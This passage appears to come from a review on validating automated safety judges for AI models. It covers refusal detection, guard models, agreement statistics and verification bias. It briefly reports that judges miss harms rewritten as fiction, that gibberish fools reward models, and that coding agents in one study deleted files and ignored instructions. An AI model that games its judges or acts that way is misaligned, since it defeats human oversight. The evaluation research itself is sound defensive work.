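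### Where refusal and harm come apart

Better detection solves only part of the problem, because even a perfect refusal detector would make mistakes about harm.

Phrase matching can mistake a harmful response for a refusal when the model uses refusal wording but still complies. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used phrase matching to count needless refusals of harmless prompts, and warned that a model that often opens with "I'm sorry" may seem to refuse when it actually answers. On harmful prompts, this error may be common for models that write out their reasoning before answering. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports refusal wording in about 80% of these models' harmful responses. A matcher that searched the same text for the same wording would miss about four in five harmful responses, compared with one in eleven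 in the JailbreakBench test.

A model can also comply without providing anything useful. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, GPT-4o graded the responses of a model without safety training to 520 plainly worded harmful requests. The model refused 224 requests and engaged with 296, but only 143 of its responses contained specific, usable detail. A perfect refusal detector would report a failure rate of 57%, about twice the share of usable responses. The error depends on the oracle, since Llama Guard 3 labelled 92.5% of the same responses unsafe.

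The study also compared three ways of training that model to be safe. The version trained on explanatory responses refused most often (352 times, compared with 331 and 315 for the others), but it also gave the most responses with highly specific harmful detail (about 27, compared with 17 and 21). These counts are too small to establish a real difference, but they show how ranking models by refusal rate could put the wrong one first if the oracle's score depends mostly on severe harm.

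None of the 1,222 refusals across the study's four versions contained usable harmful detail. This is weaker support for passing refusals unchecked than it seems, because the result is partly circular. The same grader labelled both refusals and harmful detail, and its instructions counted a response as a refusal if it "does not actually provide the requested harmful content".

A list of English refusal phrases also misses refusals written in Chinese. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* used a large judge for this kind of material.

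Safe partial answers are the most important case for current models in which refusal detection does not track harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a training method that encourages such answers. Older safety training taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The newer method judges the output, penalising unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewarding helpfulness. Where direct help would be unsafe, it rewards indirect help, such as general information without operational detail or a safer alternative. OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with its earlier model o3. It reported that GPT-5 was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that its answers were more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations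 and safer alternatives.

Suppose an older model responds to 1,000 harmful requests with 950 stock refusals and 50 harmful responses. Its successor gives 580 stock refusals, 400 safe partial answers and 20 harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses has fallen from 5% to 2%, but the share that a refusal detector would count as non-refusals has risen from 5% to 42%.

Partial answers can also cause the opposite error. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* has a separate category for responses that comply but add a disclaimer or ethical remarks. A phrase list containing "it's important to" would count many of these responses as refusals, whatever else they contained. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, even human annotators disagreed about whether to count a response as a refusal if it asked for clarification, corrected a false premise, or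 mentioned a limitation before giving partial help.

### Response length

Evaluators seldom use length as a harm scorer by itself. It more often helps to identify refusals, as in the 10-character minimum.

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri et al., 2025) uses length in a pre-filter. Its system searches the many responses a model could give to one prompt for a harmful one, and running a judge model on every candidate is slow. The pre-filter looks for refusal phrases in the first two sentences and sets aside short refusals, with a cut-off of 220 characters. If signs of compliance, such as computer code, appear later in the response, it removes the refusal label. A language model then checks the remaining candidates for refusals, and only those that pass both filters reach the main judge.

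The researchers give a very low priority to whatever the filters catch and return to it if time allows, because models often refuse at first and comply later. The filters therefore affect the order of the search, but they don't establish that a response is safe.

The cut-off suits models that refuse briefly. Refusals from the two Llama 3.1 models that Lin and colleagues examined averaged about 23 and 12 tokens, or roughly 100 characters or less. Models that explain themselves can write much longer refusals. Helm and colleagues deliberately chose such models when they collected 220 refusals to use as examples in their defence, and the median length was 534 characters. A short response to a harmful request is therefore often a refusal, but a long one may be either a harmful answer or a detailed refusal.

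Few studies measure length directly against harm. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports a correlation of 0.208 across 998 refusals, with longer refusals rated slightly more harmful. Length therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in harm scores, and the correlation depends on only about 37 refusals, because the other 96.3% received the safest possible score. The average refusal was about 17 words long for one version of the model and 71 for another, but both versions had the same average harm score. When the researchers padded a short refusal with empty sentences, the judge still gave it the safest score.

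The researchers ran that analysis to check whether wordy refusals had misled the judge. It provides little evidence about whether length can separate harmful answers from safe ones, because it covers only refusals and every response was capped at 100 tokens. Word counts from capped tests depend partly on the cap, and such caps are common. JailbreakBench stops responses at 150 tokens by default, and Helm and colleagues stopped them at 512.

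*HauntAttack* (2025) compares average response length with average risk for the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models. Under several attacks, the stronger models wrote longer responses and received higher risk scores. Under others, the stronger models were generally safer and sometimes wrote less. *HauntAttack* concludes that harmfulness depends on whether the model recognises the malicious intent, and not on length alone. *The Cost of Thinking* also finds some correlation between attack success and length, but it measures the length of the model's reasoning. Neither paper reports the true positive rate or false positive rate of a length cut-off, which an evaluator would need to use length as a scorer.

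### Which uses the evidence supports

Length and refusal detection are easiest to defend as ways to choose which responses the oracle reads, though how much they save depends on the model. In the running example of 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, phrase matching with the error rates from the JailbreakBench comparison would flag 6,447 responses, 91 of them harmful. A random sample of the same size would contain about 64 harmful responses, so the gain is small. A filter can do much better when its phrases are checked for each model and all the prompts are harmful, as the 72% figure suggests. A trained classifier works better when refusals vary in wording. Length is useful mainly for setting aside very short refusals.

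A scorer has to be closely related to the oracle's labels to improve an estimate, and phrase matching often isn't. With the same error rates and a 1% failure rate, subtracting the scorer's measured bias gives an estimate with about 24 times the variance of one based on the oracle labels alone. Methods that give a weak scorer less weight avoid this increase, but they could reduce variance by at most 0.3%. The possible reduction is larger when harm is common, up to 28% on the responses that GPT-4o-mini labelled for Helm and colleagues. A trained refusal classifier should do better than a phrase list if the model rarely gives safe partial answers. Length has too little evidence behind it to be the only scorer, but it may be useful as one variable in a correction fitted to oracle labels.

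Neither refusal detection nor response length can replace the oracle for measuring harm. A refusal detector can reasonably replace human labels for measuring the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, because there the evaluator wants to count refusals.

A phrase list can't replace the oracle even for a model that appears to refuse everything. In tests by Helm and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 0.000 by the phrase list. Certifying the model would still require a limit on the rate of harm among the responses the list passed. The list passed practically all of them, so setting that limit takes as many oracle labels as testing the model without a scorer. For a 1% limit, the oracle would have to label 299 responses and find them all clean.

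## How closely do small judge models agree with people and stronger judges?

How closely a small judge model's labels match a person's depends on its training examples and on how much the responses it labels and the evaluator's definition of harm resemble those examples.

### How developers build a small judge

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) turned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, into a classifier that flags unsafe responses. They collected 478,532 pairs of prompts and responses, organised them under a written policy with 46 parts, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. They replaced the part of the model that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs the probability that the response so far is unsafe. Training raises this probability on responses labelled unsafe and lowers it on the others. The model flags a response if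 the probability reaches 0.975 at any token, or 0.70 at two tokens in a row.

Classifiers like this are usually called guard models, because companies use them to block harmful text in live products. Evaluators reuse them as scorers. Many guards output their label as text instead of giving a probability. WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, labels whether the request in each exchange is harmful, whether the response refuses, and whether the response is harmful.

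The alternative, which needs no labelled examples, is to give a general-purpose model a definition of harm in the prompt and ask for a verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* shows that the two approaches now overlap. Some of the guards it tested apply a built-in policy, others (such as gpt-oss-safeguard) read a policy that the user supplies, and two ordinary models received only a short instruction to classify. An evaluator can change a prompted model's policy by editing a paragraph, but changing a built-in policy generally requires new labels and retraining.

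Training can also teach a guard the wrong task. In the 478,532 pairs, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the model could get most labels right by judging only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues checked for this with matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. Their first guard labelled both responses correctly in only 13.9% of these matched pairs. An evaluator who used that guard to compare two models on the same harmful prompts would have seen similar failure rates for both, even if the models behaved very differently. The developers then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 responses designed to correct this, and released a model that averages the weights of the original and the copy.

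### Agreement beyond chance

Studies of judges usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), because raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. If p_o is the share of responses that two raters label alike, and p_e is the share they would label alike by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If 1% of responses are harmful, a scorer that labels every response harmless agrees with the oracle on 99% of them, but its κ is 0.

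Kappa has its own weakness, because it changes with the share of harmful responses even when the judge stays the same. The scorer in the running example, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, has a κ of 0.25 when 1% of responses are harmful and 0.85 when half are. So two κ values are comparable only if harm was about equally common in both samples. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a κ of 0.86 with a person and 0.67 with GPT-4o. The gap may come from the samples, since the one the person labelled contained extra unsafe responses. In the GPT-4o sample, the two models gave the same label 95.2% of the time, which together with the κ of 0.67 implies that only about 8% of responses were harmful.

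The same thing happens when harm is very common. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of chatbots acting as counsellors, a model's labels matched experts' labels on 78% to 87% of samples, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39.

### What fine-tuning bought on SORRY-Bench

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran a large early comparison of judges. They wrote 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories and collected 16 responses to each, half of them to reworded, translated or encoded versions of the request. Six of the researchers labelled the 7,040 responses as fulfilling or refusing the request, and 30.4% were labelled as fulfilling it. The team used 2,640 of the labels to fine-tune judges and the other 4,400 to test them. The times below are for one pass over the benchmark.

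| Judge | κ as released or prompted | κ after fine-tuning | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | not reported | 260 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.715 | 0.825 | 100, then 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.539 | 0.810 | 18, then 11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.390 | 0.808 | 12, then 10 |
| BERT (a small text classifier) | not reported | 0.746 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 0.606 | not reported | 13 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.525 | not reported | 16 |
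| Llama Guard 2 | 0.390 | not reported | 13 |
| Phrase matching | 0.373 | not applicable | about 0 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's agreement from roughly the level of phrase matching to slightly above GPT-4o's, in about a twenty-fifth of the time. No other method worked as reliably. Asking Llama-3-8B to reason first gave a κ of −0.51, because the model often refused to judge the unpleasant material and the researchers counted each refusal as a disagreement.

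Part of the gain is specific to this benchmark. The training and test labels cover different responses to the same 440 requests, so every tuned judge had been trained on labelled responses to each request it was tested on. The tuned judges had also learned the benchmark's definition of a positive, which is a response that fulfils the request. A different definition may be why Llama Guard 2 did so badly here after agreeing with experts on 87.7% of responses in the JailbreakBench comparison. SORRY-Bench includes requests for legal advice, for example, and a guard with a different policy could reasonably mark as safe a response that Xie and colleagues counted as fulfilment.

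If the judge flags as many responses as the people did, a κ of 0.81 on these responses corresponds to about 92% raw agreement, with a TPR of about 87% and an FPR of about 6%. These rates are close to those of the scorer in the running example.

Two other judges, the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT evaluator, date from the same period. The HarmBench classifier is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to label harmful completions, and its developers first checked it on 600 human-labelled samples. The StrongREJECT evaluator gives a graded score. It uses a language model to mark whether the response refuses and to rate how specific and convincing it is, so a vague answer scores low even if it doesn't refuse.

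### Newer guards and small general models

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) retested four guards on 100 responses from the JailbreakBench comparison, half of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses and flagged 22% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% and WildGuard 2%, and each flagged 12% of the safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses. WildGuard's 2% is one response out of 50, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 9%. The researchers also warn that the newer guards may have trained on very similar data.

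Small judge models look worse on larger benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues compiled results on six sets of labelled responses, taking the scores of competing guards from other reports. The measure is F1, which combines the TPR with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and is high only if both are.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
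| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 80.9 | 88.2 | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 81.3 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 76.3 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 81.4 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 83.6 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 78.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 71.9 |

Model size makes little difference, with the smallest Qwen3Guard scoring within about two points of one 13 times larger. The benchmark matters much more, since every guard except HaloGuard scores at least 16 points lower on SafeRLHF than on HarmBench. HaloGuard's lead on those two benchmarks may be inflated, because its developers used errors on all six benchmarks to design the second round of training, although they kept the test responses out of the training data. On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard missed 30.1% of harmful responses.

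Some of the errors come from the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19.4% at least partly to wrong labels and 18.1% to a difference in policy.

Guards can also produce similar failure rates while flagging different responses. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, Llama Guard flagged 14% of responses on average, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. But agreement between pairs of guards was only κ = 0.47 to 0.66, and each guard was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm.

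Small general models agree well with people in the few direct comparisons available. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, the best of four judges tested. Of its 14 errors, 13 were missed harms, so its TPR was about 88% and its FPR about 1%. Missed harms are the more dangerous kind of error for a certificate.

### The WildGuard audit

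The most careful recent check of a guard model is in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether repeating a model's training leaves it vulnerable to the same attacks. The researchers scored responses with WildGuard's refusal label, counting any response not labelled a refusal as a successful attack. Two of them then labelled samples by hand without seeing WildGuard's labels, and settled their disagreements before comparing their labels with WildGuard's.

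The first audit covered 1,200 responses from 15 models to both ordinary and jailbreak prompts. The researchers had predicted an accuracy of at least 0.90 and a κ of at least 0.8. After they weighted the sample to represent all the responses, accuracy was 0.880. WildGuard and a second guard had labelled 40% of the sampled responses differently. Without weighting, accuracy was 0.758 and κ was 0.517. The κ between the two people was 0.766.

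The second audit covered only jailbreak prompts, where the judge had been weakest in the first audit. It included 400 responses from the study's 150 main models.

| Share of responses to jailbreak prompts | People | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Not a refusal | 29.7% | 54.9% |
| WildGuard flags, people call a refusal | | 25.9% |
| WildGuard passes, people call compliance | | 0.7% |

WildGuard flagged 97.7% of the responses that people counted as compliance, but only 52.8% of its flags were right. It wrongly flagged about 37% of refusals, and its false positives outnumbered its false negatives by almost 40 to 1. Correcting for these errors cut the average attack success rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

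This audit tests refusal labels, so it doesn't measure how well WildGuard's separate harm label works. The audited models were also unusually small, at 1 billion parameters each, and may refuse more clumsily than a commercial model. Still, WildGuard's errors run in the opposite direction from GPT-4o-mini's, so evaluators can't assume which way a small judge errs without measuring it on the label they plan to use.

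### Why a tuned judge can fail under another policy

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four open judges fine-tuned to rate the general quality of answers. Each did well on its own test set. JudgeLM, which picks the better of two answers, was right 82.4% of the time on its own test set, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. Prometheus, which grades one answer at a time, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades on its own test set, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.

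The small judges' performance fell when the task changed. Prometheus scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test, and 54.2% when it graded the two answers separately and the researchers compared the grades. On a test of toxic content, Prometheus and a third judge, Auto-J, had F1 scores of 58 and 52, compared with 83 for GPT-4. Rewriting the prompt to focus specifically on toxicity barely changed either score.

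Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned these language models into classifiers for a single task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a much simpler text classifier, on JudgeLM's data. Its accuracy was 81.3%, almost the same as JudgeLM's.

This is unsurprising given how guards are trained. If every training example carries the same policy text, that text can't help predict which responses have which label, so training rewards the model for learning what flagged responses look like but not for using the policy. The judge will match a larger one as long as new responses resemble the training examples and the definition of harm doesn't change. If an evaluator later edits the policy, the judge may give nearly the same labels as before.

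Newer guards are trained on many policies to address this. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a guard that reads rules written by the user, and reports strong results on rules the guard had not seen in training. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) used a harder test. It took exchanges that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct label became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its label to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

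Li and colleagues were promoting a competing guard, and their figures show that following the policy is not enough. Qwen3-4B, a general model, was more responsive to the rules than DynaGuard but much worse at spotting violations. With the full policy in place, its F1 without reasoning was 27, about half of DynaGuard's 57.

Other attempts had similar results. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from one benchmark's training set to its guard's training data. The guard's score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two others barely changed. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a model trained only on the policy at one end of a five-level scale labelled every image safe and scored zero under the other four policies.

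Changing only the format of a response can make a judge less accurate, even under the same policy. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as stories, and a person who relabelled them gave the same labels as before. The HarmBench classifier's missed-harm rate rose from 12% to 36% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%, while Llama Guard 3's fell slightly. These rewrites weren't meant to fool the judges, and deliberate attacks can cause far more errors.

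### Averaging cheap judges

An evaluator can also combine several small judges. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models used a 1-to-10 scale to grade the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI agents writing software. The failures included leaked passwords, unwanted deletions and ignored instructions, so the task differs from judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

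Averaging the grades of two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. The pair that Apollo recommends, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, costs $0.044 per record, while Claude Opus 4.8, the best single judge, costs $0.42. Averaging repeated runs of one model helped much less, because it averages out the model's random noise but leaves its bias. Different models have different biases, which partly cancel when their grades are averaged.

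Averaging judges' scores cancels less of their error when their errors are more strongly correlated. If two judges have errors of equal variance with correlation r, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + r)/2, which halves it if the errors are independent. Apollo found correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of Claude models, and at that level averaging removes only 11% of the variance. Every winning combination of two or three judges included models from more than one company. Apollo chose those combinations on the same data it used to score them, so their measured advantage is an upper bound.

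The reference grades also came from language models. Apollo built a longer process with several models, gave it the failure each record contained, and refined it until it matched the researchers' view in 99 of 100 cases. Apollo describes the result as circular, since a judge scores well by agreeing with that process. The finding is good evidence that mixing model families brings cheap judges closer to an elaborate automatic oracle, but weaker evidence that it brings them closer to people.

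### Stronger judges and people

Agreement with a stronger judge is easy to measure, but it can overstate how accurate a small judge is. Suppose a large judge misses 20 of the 100 harmful responses in the running example because they are written as fiction, and a small judge trained on its labels misses the same 20. The two agree perfectly, with a κ of 1, and both give a failure rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 1%. Comparing them would not show that these responses were missed. If the large judge disagrees with people on 5% of responses and the small judge disagrees with the large one on 5%, the small judge could disagree with people on up to 10%.

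Several of the results above have this problem. JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's labels and scored against GPT-4's labels on their own test sets, so their high scores there partly measure imitation. In Apollo's study, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model had with the reference grades. Chang and colleagues used human labels to measure shared errors directly, and found that when WildGuard and Qwen3Guard gave the same refusal label, both were wrong between 5% and 9% of the time.

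People also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had an average κ of 0.74 with three human annotators on 80 examples, while the humans had 0.68 with one another. Agreeing with people about as well as they agree with each other is a reasonable standard for a judge that replaces one annotator, but it doesn't show that the models would match a panel's considered verdict.

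*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows how much results can depend on which person provides the reference labels. Two people and a Gemini model labelled the same 1,050 exchanges. The first person called 161 of them harmful, the second 103 and the model 163. The model had a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 3% against the first person's labels, and a TPR of 91% and an FPR of 7% against the second's. The failure rate was 15.3% by the first person's labels and 9.8% by the second's, so under a limit of 12% the exchanges would fail with the first person as the oracle and pass with the second.

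## How should a substitute scorer be validated?

When two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges, one person's labels put the failure rate above a 12% limit and the other's put it below. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as harmful, and whose judgement to use, before measuring how well a substitute scorer detects harm. A validation study then compares the scorer's labels with the oracle's on responses like those the scorer will rate in use.

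### Planning and running the study

The evaluator starts by writing down a definition of harm, including how to label a response that mixes a refusal with usable detail. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled 105 responses from Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, after practising on 30 others. The automatic label matched the person's on 72 of the 105 (68.6%). Having more than two categories made matching harder, and the researchers note that agreement also depends partly on how the written guidelines treat mixed responses. The definition then has to stay fixed, because editing it after seeing where the scorer and the oracle disagree will make the scorer look better than it is.

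The sample should have the same mix of models, attacks, topics and languages that the scorer will face, and it must include responses that the scorer passed. A random sample meets both conditions but contains few harmful responses. At a 2% failure rate, 1,000 random responses include about 20 harmful ones. If the scorer flags 18 of them, its estimated TPR is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 safe responses, its estimated FPR is 5%, with a much narrower interval from 3.7% to 6.6%.

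Narrowing the TPR interval to about five points on either side takes roughly 140 harmful responses, which means labeling about 7,000 responses chosen at random. Labeling extra responses from prompts that are likely to produce harm requires fewer labels, but the evaluator must then record each response's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

Human annotators should not know the scorer's label or which model wrote the response. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that process audio, hid the model, the defence and the judge's label from its annotators. The annotators labelled 186 of 500 responses unsafe. The judge flagged 183 of those and 43 of the 314 safe ones, giving it a true positive rate of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 13.7%.

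Even a well-run study can report misleading error rates if it divides by the wrong total. *SARSteer* gives the judge's false negative rate as 3 out of 500, but the three missed responses should be divided by the 186 harmful ones, which gives 1.6%, with an interval from 0.3% to 4.6%. The same mistake matters more in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), where two experts labelled 270 responses. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, both as shares of all 270. Its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones, more than three times the reported 3.7%.

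A judge may also refuse to give a verdict. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that one judge's safety filter stopped it from rating many of the worst responses. The judge was Fanar. Dropping such cases removes the responses that the evaluation is meant to catch. The evaluator should decide in advance whether a missing verdict counts as a flag or a pass, and report how many verdicts were missing.

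Error rates should be measured separately for each kind of prompt. Suppose a scorer flags 180 of 200 harmful responses, for a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%. It might have flagged 170 of the 175 that answer plain requests but only 10 of the 25 written as fiction, which gives TPRs of 97% and 40%. With only 25 fiction responses, the 95% confidence interval for their TPR runs from 21% to 61%, but even 61% is too low for the scorer to be used to screen fiction.

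Finally, the evaluator needs a test set that played no part in choosing the scorer. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 judge prompts, each with a true TPR of 80%, on 100 harmful responses. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to have a TPR of about 87% by luck. The evaluator can use one set of labelled responses to edit prompts and pick a cut-off, but must measure the final error rates on responses that nobody has used before.

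### Choosing a measure of agreement

Validation studies most often report raw agreement, which is the least informative summary when harm is rare. The table compares three hypothetical scorers on 10,000 responses, 200 (2%) of them harmful.

| Scorer | Harmful responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Raw agreement | κ | Balanced accuracy | TPR with FPR set to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
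| Flags nothing | 0 of 200 | 0 of 9,800 | 98.0% | 0 | 50.0% | not applicable |
| Sensitive | 180 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 94.9% | 0.40 | 92.5% | 60% |
| Reluctant | 100 of 200 | 20 of 9,800 | 98.8% | 0.62 | 74.9% | 70% |

The scorer that flags nothing agrees with the oracle more often than the sensitive scorer, which finds 90% of the harmful responses. Kappa is zero for the scorer that flags nothing, but it still ranks the reluctant scorer, which misses half of the harmful responses, above the sensitive one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of safe responses that the scorer passes, ranks the sensitive scorer highest.

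*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a result close to the first row. A small judge matched the author's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of 54 items, while giving every item the most common label would have matched 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14, and the judge missed all 11 items labelled as risky. It performed this poorly even though its prompt described the expected behaviour for each item, which should have made the task easier.

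Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) make the case for balanced accuracy in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta. They start from the flag-rate equation, in which TPR − FPR, called Youden's J, is the factor by which a scorer shrinks the gap between two models' failure rates. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks scorers in the same order as J. Unlike kappa, it does not change with the share of harmful responses in the sample.

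In one example, two judges score 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Judge A finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and kappa (0.42 to 0.38), but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five models 75% of the time, compared with 68% when the judge was chosen by accuracy and 62% by F1.

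J measures how much of the difference between two models remains in a judge's scores, but it doesn't measure the noise that false alarms add. The simulation drew failure rates from 1% to 50%, so failures were usually common. For two models with failure rates near 2%, judge B would need about 8% fewer responses than judge A to detect the same small difference, even though B has a lower J. Balanced accuracy is therefore a good default for comparing models that fail often, but it is less reliable when failures are rare.

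Evaluators can also compare TPRs at a fixed FPR. If the scorers give numerical scores, the evaluator adjusts each one's cut-off until it flags the same share of safe responses, say 1%, and then compares the shares of harmful responses they flag. In the table, this reverses the ranking by balanced accuracy. Much of the sensitive scorer's lead came from a looser cut-off, and the reluctant scorer finds more harmful responses at the same FPR. For a screen, it makes more sense to fix the TPR at the level that safety requires and compare FPRs. Neither comparison works for a judge that returns only a verdict, because it has no cut-off to adjust.

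The evaluator should publish the TPR and FPR beside any headline figure, because judges err in different directions. In *UDHRBench*, three of four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. For Fanar, false negatives outnumbered false positives by as much as 20 to 1. Collot and colleagues also recommend inspecting the individual error rates, and note that their argument assumes those rates are the same for every model compared.

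### Verification bias

An evaluator who sends the oracle only the responses that the substitute scorer flagged can count false alarms but not missed harms. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. In medicine, it arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who screened positive.

The sensitive scorer in the table flags 670 responses, and the oracle confirms that 180 of them (27%) are harmful. The oracle labels only the flagged responses, so its labels would be the same whether the scorer missed 20 harmful responses or 2,000. An evaluator who calculates the TPR from these labels alone gets 180 out of 180, or 100%, because they include none of the harmful responses that the scorer missed.

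Labelling a few passed responses helps only if the evaluator weights them correctly. Suppose the oracle also labels 500 of the 9,330 passed responses, chosen at random, and finds one harmful. Pooling the labels without weighting them gives a TPR of 180 out of 181, or 99.4%. But each of the 500 stands for almost 19 passed responses, so the one missed harm represents about 19, and the TPR is nearer 91%, close to the true value of 90%.

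That estimate is fragile because it depends on a single response. About a third of the time, a sample of 500 would contain no missed harm, and the estimated TPR would be 100%. The evaluator could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the scorer missed fewer than about 56 harmful responses, which puts the TPR above roughly 76%. The number of passed responses the oracle can label, rather than the number of flagged ones, therefore usually limits how precisely a validation study can estimate missed harm.

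*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* shows why the effort is worthwhile. Its experts labelled a stratified random sample that included responses the judge had passed, and found 26 harms the judge had missed, which the researchers describe as subtle. An audit of only the flagged responses would have found just the judge's ten false alarms, suggesting that the reported attack success rates were slightly too high, when they were too low once both kinds of error were counted.

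### When the oracle is wrong

Errors in the oracle's labels, which have so far served as the truth, can make a good scorer look bad. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a 2% failure rate, and the oracle labels all 200 correctly but also labels 98 safe responses (1%) as harmful. A perfect scorer would flag only 200 of the 298 responses the oracle labeled harmful, so its measured TPR would be 67%. When harm is rare, even a small share of wrong labels can outweigh most of the scorer's real errors.

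Errors that the scorer and the oracle share make the scorer look better than it is. Evaluators often ask an expert to review the responses on which the two disagree. This corrects some labels, but the expert never sees the responses that both got wrong, so the corrected error rates are too low. The expert should also review a random sample of the responses on which the two agree.

A second model is a weak substitute for that expert. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked labels. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, and only 2% of the invalid labels were caught by all 14. If the models' errors had been independent, each model would have had to miss about 91% of the invalid labels for all 14 to miss the same 26%, and then almost none would have been caught by all 14. The models tended to miss the same labels, so adding more models of the same kind would have caught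 few of the remaining invalid ones.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that top-ranked reward models can score certain meaningless text above good answers from GPT-5, even though they give random gibberish low scores. An evaluator who uses a reward model as the oracle therefore needs people to read some of the responses it rates highest.

Validation is harder when a careful rater could defend more than one answer, a problem that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most validation studies force raters to choose one answer. People and models may choose differently among the defensible answers, so a study can record a disagreement even when both read the response the same way.

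Suppose people rate both "harmful" and "safe" as reasonable labels for each of 100 borderline responses, but pick "safe" when they must choose one. Judge A also rates both labels as reasonable but picks "harmful". Judge B rates only "safe" as reasonable. Judge B's choices match people's on all 100 responses and judge A's match on none, even though judge A and the people rate the same labels as reasonable. A study that selects the judge with the most matching choices would pick judge B, which is the wrong judge if the policy is to block anything that could reasonably count as harmful.

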